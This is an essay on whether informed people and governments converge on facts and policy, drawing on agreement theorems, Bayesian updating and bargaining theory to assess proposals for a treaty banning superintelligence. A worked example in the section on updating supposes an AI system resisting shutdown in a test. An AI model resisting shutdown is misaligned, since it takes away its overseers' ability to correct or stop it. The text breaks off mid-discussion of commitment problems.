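# Do informed people converge on policy? The evidence, and what it means for AI treaties

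## The assumption and the proposals that rest on it

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Several researchers and campaign groups want governments to ban its development by treaty because they expect it to escape human control and cause human extinction. Under such a treaty, governments would give up a technology that many people expect to bring wealth and military power. Its advocates generally think governments will accept that loss once they understand the experts' arguments. Economists, psychologists and international relations scholars have long studied whether informed people come to agree, mostly without AI in mind.

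The clearest statement of the expectation is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI's *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* answers the question in its title with "Not if they understand the threat."

1. Nobody is close to being able to direct a superintelligence, so building one would kill everyone, its makers included.
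2. Leaders take gambles and start wars, but they do not pursue their own destruction. North Korea broke international law to build nuclear weapons and has not used them on its enemies.
3. A government that understood the first point would therefore gain nothing by rushing ahead. It would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it.
4. People who imagine a country cheating are imagining leaders who misjudge the odds, for instance leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. MIRI grants that some state might be reckless enough to try at those odds, and holds that the real odds are nothing like them.

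The argument depends almost entirely on its first step. North Korea has refrained from using its weapons, but it did build them, and a superintelligence treaty would have to prevent the building. The comparison works only if building a superintelligence is itself fatal, which is what the first step claims. The fourth step can become circular. If every government that breaks the ban is judged to have failed to understand, no behaviour could count as evidence against the claim. A fair test needs to measure understanding separately from what people decide, for example by checking whether they can state the argument correctly.

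MIRI calls for monitoring and strict enforcement as well as persuasion. It argues that if the leaders of six major powers, including the United States, China and Russia, came to believe that their survival depended on nobody building superintelligence, and said plainly that they would act in self-defence, even a leader who disagreed probably would not test them. If one did, the signatories might have to use military force, and MIRI cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. The plan therefore requires persuading only the governments strong enough to coerce the others. That is a smaller task than convincing the world, but it still means persuading the United States and China, because no coalition could easily coerce either of them.

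### Other proposals that count on shared understanding

ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for a ban on superintelligence, has built its campaign on the same expectation. Its plan, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, has two steps: design the policies, then inform every relevant person in the democratic process and get them to take a stance. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour call awareness "the bottleneck". They write that most lawmakers they meet have never heard the problem explained in plain terms, and that one honest conversation is often enough to persuade them. They also expect little conflict between interest groups or between countries, since extinction would harm them all.

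Miotti and his co-authors hold that countries' interests will align as long as there is "a significant risk" of extinction. This is a weaker condition than MIRI's, because MIRI concedes that a 5% risk might not stop everyone. If 5% counts as significant, the two accounts conflict. Miotti and his co-authors also acknowledge in an endnote that experts have no consensus on how to build superintelligence safely, and that the one thing most can agree on is that it will not kill us if nobody builds it. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 99% can both accept that.

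They estimate about a 10% chance of achieving a ban with a budget of $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million, figures they produced "mostly by gut feeling". One hurdle they list is that major powers, including the United States and China, must conclude that taking part serves their national interests, or else the coalition must be strong enough to deter the countries that stay out. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, proposes deterring them with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation, and argues that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building superintelligence.

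Alfour (2026) makes a bolder claim in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, which divides advocacy into attention, information, persuasion and action. Alfour calls persuasion "literally the easiest step", since people already care about staying alive. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post, similarly argues that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk, and that this is the main reason they are not worried. Both claims are the author's estimates, and the second is the assumption in question.

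Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue for cooperation on strategic grounds. They assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. They argue that these assumptions, which might seem to justify a race, also make one extremely dangerous, because it raises the risk of great-power war, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. They describe the result as a trust dilemma, or assurance game, and not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma each side prefers to hold back, but only if it trusts the other to do the same. That makes cooperation possible, but two governments that fully understood the danger could still race because neither trusted the other.

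David Manheim, a policy researcher, links shared views to treaties most directly. Manheim argues that negotiators can settle the rules of an AI treaty later, because countries with clear and largely shared goals tend to end up with strong treaties. This is a reply to the common objection that nobody knows what the rules would be. On this view, the critical questions are whether a joint global risk requires action and whether verification and enforcement are possible, and Manheim reads the experts as answering yes to both.

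Manheim supports the argument mainly with two cases. Governments began work on a pandemic treaty in 2021 without agreeing what it was for, and in Manheim's judgement it ended up with almost no real commitments. Nuclear powers broadly shared the goal of avoiding nuclear war, and over the decades they concluded several treaties on testing, proliferation and arsenals. Manheim also mentions a case that fits the argument less well. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of all nuclear weapons in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union responded with its own plan. The two governments shared the goal but disagreed on how to reach it, and they had no agreement on proliferation for about two decades. A shared goal may therefore be necessary for a strong treaty, but it was not enough in 1946.

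### Three things that "agreement" can mean

These authors use words like "understand", "agree" and "on board" to describe different outcomes, which is part of the difficulty. Two countries that fish the same sea can illustrate the differences.

*Agreement on facts* means the parties give about the same probability to the same claims about the world. For example, both countries' scientists put the chance that the fish stock collapses within ten years at 60%.

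*Agreement on policy* means that the parties favour the same action, which depends on their values as well as on the facts. Both governments want smaller catches, but a country with poor coastal villages could easily accept the 60% and still prefer ten years of income.

*Agreement to be bound* means that the parties accept and keep an enforceable commitment. Whether they do so also depends on what they expect others to do. In a fishing treaty, for example, both countries sign a quota, let inspectors aboard their boats and stay within the limit. A government that wants smaller catches may still refuse to sign if it expects the other fleet to cheat, while one that doubts the science may sign in return for money or to avoid a trade penalty.

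Recent diplomacy on AI shows how far general agreement can be from a binding treaty. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the opening of the UN General Assembly that September, when a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards on AI were "unravelling". On the same day, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. A day later, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The declaration is an agreement on policy, but in very general terms. It is some distance from a treaty with inspectors, and the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, had ruled out being bound.

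Not every proposal needs all three. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which countries would pause AI when AI safety institutes, the bodies that assess advanced models, determine that the risks have become unacceptable. Countries could sign it while disagreeing about the danger today. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes a smaller step still, in which the two governments would regularly exchange research and plans. These exchanges would explicitly not be a negotiation, and "a shared understanding of risk" would be one of the topics.

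| Proposal | Agreement on facts | Agreement on policy | Agreement to be bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban backed by force (MIRI) | Major powers must see building as near-certain death | Needed among the major powers | Needed among them; coercion for the rest |
| Prohibition through awareness (Miotti and colleagues) | A significant extinction risk, widely known | Needed in a strong coalition | Needed in the coalition; rewards and penalties for holdouts |
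| Cooperation instead of a race (Katzke and Futerman) | Both sides must see that a race endangers them | Follows if both put survival first | Needs mutual trust |
| Goals first, rules later (Manheim) | That the risk exists, whatever its size | A common goal | Comes out of the negotiation |
| Pause on a trigger (Existential Risk Observatory) | Can wait; the institutes judge | That a bad verdict should lead to a pause | Needed in advance |
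| US–China exchange (Brookings) | A hoped-for result | Not needed | Not needed |

### How evidence moves a belief

Agreement on facts is a matter of probabilities, so it helps to have the standard vocabulary for how they change. A *prior* is the probability a person gives to a claim before taking in a piece of evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* says how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule connecting them is simplest in odds:

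posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose two ministers are considering the claim that the first superintelligence would kill everyone. One starts at 5%, the figure in MIRI's example, and the other at 50%. Both learn that an AI system resisted shutdown in a test, and both judge this result four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The first minister's odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, or about 17%. The second's rise from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. Both understood the evidence and grew more worried, but the gap between them widened from 45 percentage points to 63.

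A third minister also starts at 5% but thinks the test was so contrived that the result was equally likely either way. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the posterior is still 5%. This disagreement is different in kind from the one between the first two ministers, and more evidence of the same sort would not resolve it. Five independent results of that strength would raise the first minister's probability above 95%, while even a thousand would leave the third minister's at 5%. When an advocate says that a politician "does not understand", the politician may have a low prior, read the evidence differently, or simply not know the facts, and a briefing reliably fixes only the lack of knowledge.

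### What would count for and against

ControlAI's campaign in the British parliaments is the closest thing to a direct test of the assumption. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza) reports that about 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed the campaign's statement after a meeting, and that 125 had signed by 5 May 2026. The article discloses that it was written by members of a group that works with ControlAI, which is a conflict of interest. The result is still striking because staffers had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

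The lawmakers' support for the statement is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks. The statement asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, not a ban. The politicians had agreed to a meeting, so they were not a random sample, and a signature does not show how likely they thought extinction was before or after the briefing. García Martínez, who led the briefings, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that recruitment sped up after the first 40 or 50 supporters, when members made introductions and saw trusted colleagues taking part. That helps a campaign, but it means that some of the persuasion came from colleagues' involvement rather than the argument. One parliamentarian also told García Martínez that they could "go home very aware and still not know what to do."

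Readers who replied to Alfour stressed that signing a statement is different from acting on it. One counted 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112 signatories at the time, looked up five at random, and found that one had spoken about superintelligence. Another argued that information may be enough to win support for a vague statement, but that a law that stops people making a lot of money requires winning people over to the underlying worldview. The campaign has since moved somewhat towards action. In March 2026, 11 members of the Commons sponsored an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

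A commenter on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, another posting of ControlAI's plan, raises a harsher objection. Elon Musk heard that AI might end humanity, believed it, and helped to start OpenAI. The commenter expects that governments that come to see AI as a superweapon will likewise want it for themselves. A reply from ControlAI's side was that entrepreneurs found companies and researchers do research whatever they hear, while democracies spread decisions across many people, which should favour caution. That may be right about democracies, but the Musk example shows that accepting the danger doesn't always lead to wanting the work stopped. A person who expects rivals to build the technology anyway can share the fear and join the race. Others hear the argument and reject the danger. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a direct reply to Miotti, is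 subtitled "You can't ban something that doesn't exist."

Anecdotes on either side will not settle this, and the wider evidence can be held to a few expectations fixed in advance.

- **Facts.** If the assumption is right, people who begin far apart and study the same material should end closer together, and the best informed should differ least. It would count against the assumption if opposed groups moved in step and stayed as far apart as before, if expert teams drew different answers from the same data, or if specialists argued for months and kept their estimates.
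- **Policy.** People who give the same probabilities should mostly favour the same action. Frequent disputes among people who accept the same facts would mean that values are doing much of the work.
- **Being bound.** Governments that shared a view of a danger should have signed enforceable treaties and kept them. Strong treaties made amid scientific dispute would suggest that agreement on facts is unnecessary, and weak ones made amid scientific unity that it is insufficient.

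However, a treaty does not require full convergence. Suppose two governments would each give up superintelligence at any extinction risk above 20%. They could sign the same ban even if one put the risk at 30% and the other at 90%. But if their estimates were 5% and 30%, only one would want the treaty, even though they would disagree much less.

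## What the mathematics of agreement proves

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people start from the same prior, and their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. This is still the best theoretical reason to expect informed people to agree on facts. The two people may have seen quite different evidence, but exchanging probabilities is enough for them to agree, without either showing the other their evidence.

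Both conditions are more demanding than they sound. A *common prior* means that the two people would hold identical probabilities if they had the same information. This applies to every claim, including how far to trust a test or an expert, so starting with the same opinion on one question is not enough. Aumann took the idea from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that differences in probability should come only from differences in information. Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. People make their figures common knowledge when they tell each other face to face and trust each other. Knowing each other's figures is a weaker condition. Aumann gives an example in which each person knows the other's figure but the figures still differ, because one person is unsure whether the other knows that person's figure.

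The proof is short. It starts with a list of every way the world could be and two advisers, Ana and Ben. Ana's information sorts the list into groups, and she knows only which group contains the truth. Ben's information sorts the same list into different groups.

1. Start with the truth and collect every possibility that Ana cannot rule out, then every possibility that Ben could not rule out in any of those cases, then Ana again, and so on until the collection stops growing. Call it C. It consists of whole groups of Ana's, and also of whole groups of Ben's.
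2. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ana's probability of danger is q. Then she would hold q in every one of her groups inside C, so for each group P(danger and group) = q × P(group).
3. Adding up the groups gives P(danger and C) = q × P(C). So q is the probability of danger for someone who knows only that the truth lies in C.
4. The same steps apply to Ben, whose probability is r. Because he and Ana share a prior, only one probability of danger goes with C, and q = r.

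Suppose Ana and Ben advise a government on whether a new AI system is dangerous, and both start with a 50% estimate that it is. Each runs a separate test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. Ana's test indicates danger and Ben's indicates safety. A danger result is four times as probable if the system is dangerous (80% against 20%), so Ana's odds go from 1:1 to 4:1 and her estimate rises to 80%. Ben's odds go to 1:4 and his estimate falls to 20%. When they announce their estimates, Ana can work out that only a safety result would have put Ben at 20%, so she divides her odds by four. Ben uses the same reasoning to multiply his by four, and both return to 50%.

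The advisers meet in the middle only because their test results cancel. If both tests had indicated danger, each adviser would have announced 80% and then moved to odds of 16:1, or 94%. *Aumann-agreement is common*, a 2023 post about the theorem, stresses that people who agree this way are pooling evidence, and that they often end up with a more extreme view than either held at the start.

### How long agreement takes

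Exchanging probabilities once does not always lead to agreement. In Aumann's example, two people toss the same coin, and neither knows how many times the other tossed it. One gets three heads and one tail, and the other gets one head and three tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are two thirds and one third. They would have given the same probabilities if the first had tossed a single head and the second a single tail. Neither can tell how much evidence the other's probability is based on, so they have to keep talking.

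John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that if two people with a common prior keep announcing their updated probabilities, they reach the same figure after a finite number of rounds. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, works through an example that can be restated as a leak in a pipeline with nine sections. Ana and Ben each estimate the probability that the leak is in section 3 or 4. It is actually in section 1. Ana's gauge shows that it is somewhere in sections 1 to 3, so she says one third. Ben's gauge shows that it is somewhere in sections 1 to 4, so he says one half. Neither learns anything new from the other's figure, so both repeat their own. But if Ana's gauge had shown sections 4 to 6, she would have concluded from Ben's "one half" that the leak was in section 4, and changed her figure to one. Since she did not, Ben rules out section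 4 and lowers his figure to one third.

Agreement of this kind can leave evidence unused. Suppose a machine fails if two switches are in the same position, and each adviser has seen one switch. Both put the chance of failure at 50%, so they agree and have no reason to continue. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known whether the machine would fail.

*The Complexity of Agreement* proves that two people need to exchange only about 1/ε² bits of information to bring their estimates within ε of each other with high probability, however much each of them knows. For a gap of ten percentage points, that is on the order of a hundred bits. The result counts against Aaronson's initial conjecture that real people disagree because the necessary conversation would take absurdly long. However, Aaronson's procedure for people with limited computing power takes time exponential in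 1/ε⁶, which is far too long to be practical. Aaronson expected later work to improve the procedure, and concluded that research into the causes of disagreement should return to why people's priors differ.

The same paper describes a property, due to the economist Robin Hanson, that people who meet the theorem's conditions can't predict whether the other's next estimate will be above or below their own, as people can in most real arguments. If Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%, she should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. Her 90% already takes account of what she learned from Bob's 5%, so if she expected him to settle lower, she should lower her own estimate now.

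In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that requires neither conversation nor a common prior. Two people who watch the same long run of evidence will eventually make nearly the same predictions about what comes next, as long as neither rules out anything the other considers possible. If they also know what each result means, and danger and safety produce different patterns of results, they will learn the truth too. Suppose Ana starts at 0.1% and Ben at 20%, and they watch the 80% accurate test repeated on a dangerous system. Once danger results outnumber safety results by five, Ana is just above 50%. Once the lead reaches ten, both advisers are above 99.9%. This is probably the best mathematical case for informing governments and waiting, but it requires a long series of informative trials, which won't be possible if the first superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI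 believes.

### Different starting points

With only one piece of evidence, the same two advisers fare quite differently. The table gives their probabilities after evidence of various strengths.

| Likelihood ratio | Ana | Ben | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 0.1% | 20% | 20 |
| 10 | 1% | 71% | 70 |
| 100 | 9% | 96% | 87 |
| 999 | 50% | 99.6% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 91% | 99.96% | 9 |

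Evidence with a ratio of 10 moves Ana to about 1% and Ben to about 71%, so the gap widens, as it did between the first two ministers. Ana needs a ratio of about 250 to reach the 20% where Ben began, and a ratio of 999 to reach 50%. Only overwhelming evidence brings their probabilities close together. On every row Ben's odds are about 250 times Ana's, so the gap measured in odds never changes. The same arithmetic underlies parallel updating, in which opposed groups move in the same direction and stay apart.

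Announcing their figures does not help either. If Ana knows that Ben started at 20%, then when he says "71%" she learns only that he has seen evidence with a ratio of 10. She has seen the same evidence and already counted it.

People who disagree in this way can still reasonably expect information to win the other side over. Navin Kartik, Frances Lee and Wing Suen proved, under conditions that Liang sets out, that each person expects good evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. Before a single run of the 80% accurate test, Ben thinks a danger result fairly likely and expects the test to raise Ana's probability on average, though only from 0.1% to about 0.15%. Ana expects a safety result, and so expects Ben's probability to fall on average from 20% to about 15%. These expectations cannot both be right. Campaigners who are confident that governments will come round once they see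 the evidence may well be right, but people on the other side would be just as confident, so their confidence is not evidence that governments will agree with them.

### Different readings of the same warning

Advisers who share a prior about the danger can still disagree if they read the evidence differently. Suppose Ana and Ben both start at 20%, and a group of leading experts then warns that superintelligence would be fatal. Ben thinks the experts would issue such a warning with probability 90% if the danger were real and 9% if it were not. For him the ratio is 10, so he moves to 71%. Ana thinks that experts in this field give such warnings whether or not the danger is real. For her the ratio is 1, as it was for the minister who thought the shutdown test was contrived, so she stays at 20%.

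Strictly speaking, this is another difference in priors. As Aaronson points out, a true common prior would include a shared view of how to weigh every kind of evidence. But it calls for a different remedy. Ana might change her mind if she saw cases where the same experts had examined a technology and declared it safe, because those cases would show that their alarm is not automatic.

Ana's view of the experts is extreme, but smaller doubts can also cause a great deal of disagreement. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) proved this. In its main example, with numbers added, Ana and Ben both start at 50% and will watch an endless run of test results. Ana is 99% sure that the results are right about 70% of the time (between 68% and 72%). Ben is 99% sure that they are right about 90% of the time (between 88% and 92%). Each spreads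 the remaining 1% evenly over every possible rate, including rates at which the test is wrong more often than right.

In the long run, 70% of the results indicate danger. Ana expected that rate from a dangerous system, so she ends more than 99.9% sure that the system is dangerous. Ben expected 90% from a dangerous system and 10% from a safe one, but allowed a 1% chance that he was wrong about the test. Because 70% fits neither figure, he concludes that he was wrong, and in that case he considers a 70% rate equally probable whether the system is dangerous or safe. He therefore stays at 50%, although he has seen the same results as Ana. If he had been completely certain about the test, he would have attributed the 70% to chance and agreed with her.

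Acemoglu and his co-authors illustrate the idea with the example of inspectors searching for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence, and at three sites it looks like proof. But if the inspectors find it everywhere in the country, a sensible person begins to suspect the detector. Something similar could happen with AI safety tests. If every system failed every test, some officials would conclude that the systems were dangerous and others that the tests were badly designed.

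This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins. In the long run Ana and Ben agree that 70% of future results will indicate danger, but they disagree about what the results mean, and the policy depends on that. Two governments could likewise agree on how often AI systems will resist shutdown in next year's tests and still disagree widely about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that some tiny doubt can always break long-run agreement, but not every tiny doubt does. In their main family of cases, agreement survives if the probability people assign to results falls very quickly as those results get further from what they expect. They also prove that when the doubt is small enough, the two people's beliefs come close together and stay close for a long time before they drift apart. A treaty negotiation might fit within that period.

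### What the two must know about each other

Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, found four further unstated assumptions in Aumann's proof. It must be common knowledge between the two people which prior they share, that each updates by Bayes' rule, that each updates only on true information, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. All of this can be true of two people without being common knowledge between them. Lederman shows that weakening any one of the four assumptions allows them to share a prior, know each other's probabilities and still disagree.

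In a variant of the first example, mistaken suspicions are enough to prevent agreement. Ana and Ben again start at 50%, run their 80% accurate tests, and hold 80% and 20%. This time Ana wrongly thinks there was an even chance that Ben ran no test and simply started at 20%, and Ben has the matching suspicion about her. Ana works out that she would hear "20%" with probability 60% if the system is dangerous and 90% if it is safe. The ratio is two thirds, so she drops only from 80% to 73%. Ben rises only from 20% to 27%. Announcing the new figures changes nothing, because they don't reveal who ran a test. Ana would also have moved to 73% if she had started at 80% without one. Both are honest and reason correctly from the same prior, but they stay at 73% and 27% because neither is sure that the other started at 50% and ran a test.

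People do seem to doubt one another in roughly this way. *Diverging Opinions* (2012) found that participants in a laboratory experiment discounted information when it reached them through other people's actions, but not when they saw it directly. The paper suggests that they were too sceptical of other people's ability to make decisions. If officials behave the same way, watching a test may persuade them more than hearing what experts concluded from it, but only if they can interpret the evidence unaided.

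All of these results assume that people know how probable each possible piece of evidence is under each hypothesis. But readers of an expert report often don't know how the panel arrived at it. In *Inertial Updating with General Information*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026) model a reader who trusts the report and adopts the belief closest to their prior that is consistent with it. But "closest" has several reasonable definitions, which all match Bayes' rule in ordinary cases and lead to different beliefs in others.

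In their example, two policymakers give three outcomes the same probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. A scientific panel reports that the true probabilities are either 30%, 37.5% and 32.5%, or 33.5%, 40.5% and 26%. One policymaker adopts the first set and the other adopts the second, although they shared a prior, read the same report and believed it. The gap is small, at most 6.5 percentage points, and Dominiak and colleagues chose the numbers so that the two sets are almost equally close to the prior. They prove that such readers still agree when a report gives a range for a single event, such as a 10% to 20% chance. Readers may disagree when the report offers two competing scenarios and does not say which is more likely.

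### Two explanations of lasting disagreement

Real disagreements last, and most people can predict that they will. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, take that as evidence about the people involved. They first argue that most of Aumann's conditions can be relaxed. For example, two people who are only nearly certain of each other's views and honesty must still have nearly equal probabilities. The common prior can't be relaxed in the same way, because people with different priors can easily disagree. Cowen and Hanson then ask what sort of difference in priors would explain actual disagreements.

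Cowen and Hanson think people disagree because each begins with the belief that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. Combined with accidents of mood and framing, such a belief could produce endless disputes. Yet people readily criticise self-flattering beliefs in others. Cowen and Hanson therefore call typical disagreements dishonest, meaning that people break a standard they expect others to meet and self-deception keeps them from noticing, not that most people are lying.

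Theorists disagree about whether different priors can ever be rational. Some treat a prior like a taste, which nobody can get wrong. Cowen and Hanson reply that almost any belief would then count as rational. They add that if chance gave Ana one prior and Ben another, it is hard to see why Ana should prefer hers. Aumann was less sure. Many people respect each other and still disagree, and he thought this might count against the idea of a common prior, but not conclusively, since they may suspect each other of systematic bias.

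*Aumann-agreement is common* answers that people overlook all the times the theorem works. It describes a holiday in Norway during which the author and his wife took the word of ferry companies, museums and strangers dozens of times. When someone told them that a storm had closed their railway line, for example, they believed it and looked for a flight. Each case began as a disagreement in the theorem's sense, because two parties gave different probabilities to the same claim, but it ended too quickly for anyone to call it one. People remember the disputes where trust is missing, as in politics, where the parties often want different things and have good reason to suspect each other of slanting the facts.

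Davis (2026), in *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World*, accepts much of this but still sides with Cowen and Hanson about lasting disputes. When someone who has just read the timetable says that the bus will come in six minutes, the listener believes it at once. But when people keep disagreeing predictably, Davis infers that at least one of them is acting as if they had a goal other than the truth, perhaps without realising it. A reader replied that two honest people will also fail to converge if one wrongly takes the other for a swindler.

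The reader is right, as the example of Ana and Ben at 73% and 27% shows. Lasting disagreement means that at least one of the theorem's conditions has failed, but we can't tell from the disagreement alone which one failed or who was at fault. In the campaigns described earlier, a lawmaker who has never heard the case for extinction risk is like the passenger without a timetable, and one meeting with a trusted person may be enough. The comparison doesn't fit a lawmaker who already knows the argument and suspects the people making it of exaggerating. This account fits García Martínez's observation that lawmakers signed more readily once trusted colleagues had signed.

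### Values and incentives

All of these theorems concern agreement on facts, and the two fishing countries could agree on those and still want different policies. In *Agreeing to Disagree Politically*, Taylor and Bosworth (2020) worked out what it would take to extend Aumann's result to policy. People would have to be impartial about their own values as well as their own evidence, giving no value extra weight in public decisions because it was theirs. Everyone would also have to know that everyone else was being impartial. A manufacturer who profits from a tariff and a consumer who pays for it would then support the same trade policy, while privately preferring different ones. Taylor and Bosworth acknowledge that a reader could take such a strange conclusion as a reason to reject their notion of impartiality. Governments negotiating a treaty rarely aim for such impartiality, because their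 voters or ruling parties expect them to put national interests first.

The theorems also assume that people report their probabilities honestly. A government that privately fears superintelligence might play down its fear to get more in return for signing. Once others know it has this motive, they can learn little from the probability it states.

Honest governments that want the same thing can still fail to act together, as a puzzle by the economist Ariel Rubinstein shows. Two players, Ana and Ben, each choose between a safe option and a joint project. The project succeeds only if conditions are right and both join, and a player who joins alone loses more than they would gain from success. Only Ana learns whether conditions are right. If they are, her computer emails Ben, his computer confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost.

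Liang sets out the proof that if Ana stays out when conditions are wrong, neither ever joins. If Ben receives nothing, he thinks it more likely that conditions are wrong than that an email went missing, so he stays out. If Ana gets no confirmation, it is slightly more likely that her email was lost than that his reply was, so she stays out too. The same reasoning applies to every later message. Real people would probably join after a few confirmations, but even a hundred confirmations fall short of common knowledge. If both had heard the news in the same room, each could have joined, justifiably expecting the other to do the same.

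## Why shared facts need not give shared policy

Suppose two governments both put the chance that a superintelligence would end in disaster at 5%. Whether each wants to build one depends on how bad it thinks the disaster would be compared with how good success would be. Call the gain from success B, the loss from disaster L and the chance of disaster p, and count not building as zero. On average, building pays if (1 − p) × B is larger than p × L, which is the same as saying that

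p < B / (B + L)

A government that thinks the disaster would be ten times as bad as success would be good (L = 10B) accepts any risk below 1/11, or 9.1%, so it goes ahead at 5%. A government that thinks it would be a hundred times as bad accepts only risks below about 1%, so it stops. Another briefing won't resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on the facts.

| Chance of disaster | A government stops if it thinks the loss is more than |
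|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times the gain |
| 5% | 19 times the gain |
| 10% | 9 times the gain |
| 30% | 2.3 times the gain |
| 95% | one nineteenth of the gain |

Values matter a great deal to policy when the estimated chance of extinction is 1% or 5%, but hardly at all when it is 95%. To favor going ahead at 95%, a government would have to think success would be at least 19 times as good as human extinction would be bad. Almost nobody thinks that, so governments that accepted MIRI's near-certainty of extinction would nearly all want to stop. MIRI can treat understanding the danger and opposing the technology as the same thing only because its estimate is so high.

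The ratio of L to B depends on moral and political questions. Someone who counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will put L far higher than someone who counts only people alive now. Someone who hopes AI will cure diseases may count the patients who would die during a ban, which raises B. A government losing a war compares success with defeat rather than peace, which also raises B. The formula also uses the average result of a gamble, so a government that dislikes gambling would stop sooner than the table shows.

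### Whether values converge too

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls described several causes of disagreement among reasonable people, which he called the "burdens of judgment". Evidence is often complex and conflicting. People can agree on which considerations matter but weigh them differently. Many concepts are vague in hard cases, and people's life experience affects how they apply them. There are often moral considerations on both sides of a question, and no society can realise every value at once. Only the point about evidence is purely about facts, so more research would leave most of these causes in place.

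Rawls thought that people with different values could still support the same political arrangements for different reasons. One government might sign an AI treaty because it fears extinction, and another because it fears that a rival or its own generals would control the technology. But such a treaty may be harder to maintain when one of those reasons disappears.

Others hope that values would also converge if people knew enough. Two decades before co-writing MIRI's book, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal for a friendly superintelligence that drew on this idea, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. It would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and look for the desires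 that converge.

Knowledge is the only item on that list that a briefing can supply. The people negotiating a treaty have not grown up together, and nobody can make them the people they wish they were. So even if Yudkowsky's proposal would work, it gives little reason to expect information alone to produce convergence.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) doubt that even a much wiser society would converge on the right values and act on them. If there are objective moral truths, they argue, the truth may be so strange that people who discover it aren't moved to act on it. If there are none, people who start with different values have no strong reason to end up with the same ones. The disputes that remained would be what Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, calls fundamental moral disagreements, which would persist among rational people who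 know all the relevant non-moral facts and are willing to change their minds.

However, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether humanity will reach a future close to the best possible, which is a harder goal than a treaty. They think very few futures qualify. Avoiding extinction requires much less agreement, since very different ideas of a good future nearly all depend on humanity surviving. The harder dispute is over how much each person would give up to reduce the risk. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in partial agreement combined with trade, in which groups with different values each give way on what matters less to them. They warn that threats and extortion could spoil such bargains.

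### Why governments miss deals that would suit them both

Governments often fail to reach deals that would benefit them both, and war is the most destructive example. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments fight when they could settle on the likely outcome beforehand and avoid the losses. In his example, two sides can agree on how to divide $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each side ($50 minus $20), so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The same question arises about a race to build superintelligence. If racing adds to the danger, the racers should be able to find a deal that both prefer.

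Fearon's first answer is private information. Governments know things about their own strength and determination that others don't, and they can get better terms by misstating them. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could win, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence on Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. It could not just tell the Russians this, because they would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining its plans would have made them less likely to work. Russia therefore refused to make real concessions, and Japan attacked.

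A country's AI capabilities may be harder to judge from outside than its army. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong analysis that applies Fearon's theory to AI, notes that satellites can reveal the size of a rival's data centres but not which algorithms run in them. Two governments could agree completely about the danger of superintelligence and still disagree about which of them was ahead, and each might want the other to believe it was ahead.

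Even when nobody is hiding anything, a deal that suits everyone today can fail because someone will later gain by breaking it. This is called a commitment problem. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because the one who is killed can't retaliate.

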